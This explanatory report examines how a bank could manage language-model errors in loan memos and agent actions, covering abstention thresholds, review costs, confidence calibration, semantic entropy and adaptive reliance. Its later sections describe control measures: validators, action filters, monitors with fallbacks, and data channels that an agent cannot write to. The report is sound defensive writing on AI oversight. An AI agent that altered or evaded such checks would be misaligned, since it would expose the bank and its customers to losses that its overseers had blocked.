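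Training helped only partly. Moon trained one small model to abstain at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, but it answered 31% of questions at 0.5 and only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose. Both versions went back to answering 93% or more of the questions at a threshold of 0.75 when the prompt also said "Keep your reply to a few words." A bank could accidentally undo the effect of training with a similar instruction. The bank may not need a model that follows every threshold, though. Moon mentions earlier work in which models trained for one fixed penalty did well at high penalties, and a bank could train its model for the penalty that matches its own costs.

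*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a wrong answer may be a common misconception rather than a random guess. A model may repeat the misconception with great confidence, and the scoring rule would then favour answering over abstaining.

The rule also suits single questions better than memos. If the model includes only claims with at least a 90% chance of being right, a memo with 40 claims could still contain four errors on average. Abstention also doesn't prevent omissions, such as Marlow's departing customer, because the model made no claim that it could have withheld.

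### From points to dollars

A bank can replace the points with its own costs. Suppose an error costs $20,000 and a review costs $50. If e is the chance that the model's answer is wrong, using it unreviewed costs 20,000e on average. With a perfect reviewer, the cost is $50 whatever the model does. The review pays when

20,000e > 50, or e > 0.25%.

In terms of Kalai and colleagues' rule, t is 0.9975 and the penalty is 399 points, far above the values in their tests.

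Real reviewers miss errors. One who catches 65% of them misses 35%, so the average cost with review is 50 + 0.35 × 20,000e. Review lowers the average cost when 13,000e > 50, or when e is above about 0.38%. For a reviewer who catches only 30%, the threshold is 0.83%. By this arithmetic, a worse reviewer should see fewer cases, because each review prevents less loss.

The third choice is to hand the whole task to a person. If this costs $300 in wages and the person makes a $20,000 error in 1% of cases, the average total cost is $500. The table compares the three choices, assuming a reviewer catches 65% of errors.

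| Chance that the model is wrong | Use the answer | Review it | Hand the task over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $20 | $57 | $500 |
| 2% | $400 | $190 | $500 |
| 10% | $2,000 | $750 | $500 |

Handing over costs least when the chance of error is above about 6.4%. The exact figures depend on the invented costs, but most banks will probably also find that the model can work alone only within a narrow range and that review is worthwhile across a wide one.

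The bank would need about 1,200 cases in a row without an error to show with 95% confidence that a model's error rate is below 0.25%. A new tool has no such record, so the bank should start by reviewing every decision of this size.

### Estimating confidence

The threshold is useful only if the bank can estimate the chance of error for each answer. The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is, but models tend to overstate their confidence, and in Moon's test most of the stated figures were close to 100%. Software can also ask the model whether its answer is correct and read the probability it assigns to the reply "correct". Without adjustment, and with a threshold of 0.75, this probability gave worse results than never answering.

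Training may be part of the cause. After pretraining, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, but the match was weaker after the later training that made it a useful assistant. In all four of Moon's model families, overconfidence on such questions rose during preference optimisation, a later training stage in which a model learns to favour the better-rated of two answers.

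A second method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Simple comparison of the text fails because "2%" and "two per cent" look different. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by comparing meanings. Their method takes several answers, has a language model group those that imply each other, and calculates the entropy of the groups:

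H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Suppose the bank asks ten times how fast the market report expects demand for cardboard to grow. If all ten answers mean 2%, H is 0. If five mean 2%, three mean 6% and two mean 4%, H is about 1.03, and the bank should look at the report. The maximum for ten answers is 2.30, when no two agree.

According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a 2025 review, semantic entropy consistently detected errors better than individual token probabilities, and hospitals could use it without retraining a model. It requires several extra runs for every question. Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only "confabulations", meaning arbitrary wrong answers that could easily have come out differently. Kim and colleagues use the same word for almost the opposite, an error that persists however one phrases the question.

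The bank can turn either kind of score into a probability by using old claims whose truth it has established. It groups these claims by score and counts how many in each group were right. If 940 of 1,000 claims with scores near 0.9 were right, a new claim with that score has about a 94% chance of being right, provided it resembles the old ones.

Moon calibrated scores in this way and let ordinary software decide which answers to use. At t = 0.5, with calibration on the same kind of questions as the test, this clearly beat asking the model to abstain. But when the calibration questions came from one trivia set and the test questions from another, which deliberately included obscure subjects, the results at t = 0.75 were worse than never answering. A bank that calibrates its tool on large listed companies could have the same problem with small firms like Marlow.

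### Confident and consistent errors

All three methods can miss the same error, such as the repayment ratio of 1.5 that leaves out Marlow's new loan. The model may state 98% confidence because the division is correct. It may also calculate the ratio the same way in all ten runs, so the semantic entropy is zero. *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* makes the general point that output can be statistically confident and still be invalid.

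Calibration doesn't fix the other two methods. If 98% of past answers with scores this high were right, the bank will estimate a 2% chance that this one is wrong, and nothing marks it as one of the 2%. The estimate may even be too low. If reviewers overlooked the missing loan in earlier memos, the bank's records count those memos as correct, and so does any calibration based on them.

The SimpleQA results suggest how common such errors are. The two-answer safeguard left about a third of the errors for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and two thirds for Claude Opus 4.5. In most of the remaining errors, the model presumably gave the same wrong answer twice, although it may sometimes have misjudged whether its answers agreed. Claude had already abstained on a third of the questions, so the safeguard may have had fewer uncertain guesses to remove. Comparing more than two answers would catch more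 errors, but not those the model always makes.

A confidence score is therefore a good way to decide which answers need extra review, but a high score doesn't justify skipping a check that doesn't depend on the model. Recalculating the ratio from the audited accounts takes very little effort, so the bank should do it whatever the score. Comparing the answer with a different model's may also reveal an error, though leading models make many of the same errors.

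### Adjusting reliance as evidence accumulates

A bank can change how much it trusts a language model after the first day. In *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026), Samani and Atkeson, two roboticists at Carnegie Mellon University, review how engineers have long handled noisy sensors and faulty software, and apply the same methods to language models. They describe six ways to change how far a system relies on a model. The examples in the table are for Marlow's bank.

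| What can change | Example |
|---|---|
| Assignment: who does the task | An officer writes the memos for industries in which the model does badly |
| Influence: how much weight the output gets | The model's risk rating counts for a quarter of the final rating |
| Invocation: when to ask the model | The bank asks for a market summary only if its own data is out of date |
| Oversight: whether to check before use | Officers check every new loan but only a sample of renewals |
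| Persistence: whether to keep using an output | A memo expires when new accounts arrive |
| Latitude: which options the model has | The model may recommend a limit of up to $600,000 |

A decision about oversight should account for the check's own errors. Samani and Atkeson cite a study in which GPT-4 judged 100 plans for stacking blocks, 45 of them invalid. It accepted 38 of the invalid plans and rejected one valid one. Using such a check would mean paying for 100 checks and losing one good plan to stop seven bad ones. That might still be worthwhile if each check costs a cent and each bad plan costs thousands of dollars, but passing the check would not show that a plan is safe.

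The record has to show what the model wrote before anyone corrected it. In the same study, 40 of GPT-4's 100 first plans were valid, and 88 were valid after a separate program found faults and GPT-4 revised them. A bank that stored only the final versions would think the model was right 88% of the time, and might remove the program that found the faults.

If officers review only the memos that the model flags, the bank learns nothing about errors the model makes with high confidence. Samani and Atkeson recommend also checking a random sample of the rest and weighting the results. Suppose the bank reviews all 1,000 flagged memos and finds 30 errors, then checks a random 5% of the 9,000 others and finds two. Each of those two errors represents 20, so there are probably about 70 errors in total, more than half of them in unflagged memos. This estimate is rough because the sample contained only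 two errors.

After a vendor updates the system or the bank starts using it for a new kind of customer, the bank should go back to fuller checking, or at least give recent results more weight than old ones.

Samani and Atkeson say that research on adapting reliance in this way is still limited. In one of their examples, the optimisation program BORA queries a language model for suggestions only when its own search stalls, and does so sooner if earlier suggestions helped. Its best results were up to 67% better than those of a program that relied on the model alone. The examples come from laboratory optimisation, robot simulations and puzzles, where the results of a suggestion are known much sooner than a bank can tell whether a loan was sound.

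### Blocking an agent's actions

An average measured in a trial can miss the most costly errors if they are rare. One model might make a $200 error in every 100 memos, and another a $2 million error in every 10,000. These errors would cost an average of $2 a memo for the first model and $200 for the second. But a bank that tested both on 5,000 memos would probably choose the second, because it would have a 61% chance of making no errors in the trial, while the first would make about 50.

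This problem is worse for agents, which often act without a person approving each step. An agent that gets each step right 99.5% of the time has about a 22% chance of making at least one error in 50 steps, if the errors are independent. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a separate paper from July 2026, notes that an agent's later tool calls and transactions can amplify a hallucination. For example, an agent that uses an invented account number in a payment order can misdirect the money, whereas the same number in a memo would only be a false statement.

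Suppose the agent pays out loans, and a payment to the wrong account would lose the full $2 million. If a review costs $50 and catches every error, then by the earlier formula the bank should review any payment with more than a 0.0025% chance of error, or one in 40,000. To show that the agent's error rate is below that, the bank would need about 120,000 payments without an error. No confidence score or track record is likely to be good enough to justify skipping the review.

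For such errors, Samani and Atkeson recommend an independently verified mechanism that acts on the model's output. This can be a validator that checks a plan before anyone uses it, a filter that changes or stops a forbidden action as it is executed, or a monitor that watches a running system and can switch it to a safe fallback. In the block-stacking example, a validator programmed with the rules lets only valid plans reach the robot, even if GPT-4 writes many invalid ones.

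At the bank, the payment system itself could refuse any transfer unless two officers have approved the loan, the account belongs to the borrower and the amount is within the approved limit. The agent must not have a password that lets it change these rules. It can then read files, draft letters and prepare the payment without review of each step, because none of these actions moves money. A sent letter is harder to take back than a draft, so the bank might also require approval before letters go to customers.

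A fallback needs planning, because stopping an agent halfway through a task can also do harm. If the agent has closed Marlow's old credit line but not yet opened the new one, the company may be unable to pay its staff on Friday. The bank could make the agent open the new line first, or have the software undo both steps if either fails. A monitor also has to act early enough for the fallback to work.

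Many requirements have no reliable validator. No program can prove that Marlow's managers are competent, or that an agent has understood an ambiguous instruction correctly. Samani and Atkeson describe a robot planner called KnowNo that handles ambiguous instructions by asking for help. Its designers collect past instructions whose correct actions are known, and record the score the model gave each of those actions. With 99 such examples and a target of 95%, they would set the cutoff at the fifth-lowest score. For a new instruction, the robot keeps every action that scores at or above the cutoff. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the user.

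If new instructions resemble the old ones, the set of remaining actions will include the correct one at least 95% of the time, on average. That may be enough for fetching a cup, but it would allow far too many errors in loan payments. The bank should therefore use such a method only to decide when the agent asks a question, and should keep the block on the payment.

A block stops only the errors that its designers thought of. If the bank approved Marlow's loan based on a memo with the wrong repayment ratio, a correct transfer to Marlow's real account would still satisfy every payment rule above. The bank could add a rule that recalculates the ratio and requires at least 1.25. But if the agent types in the cash figure, it may enter the $1.4 million from the application form, and the loan will pass the check. The figure has to come from the audited accounts through a channel that the agent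 cannot write to.
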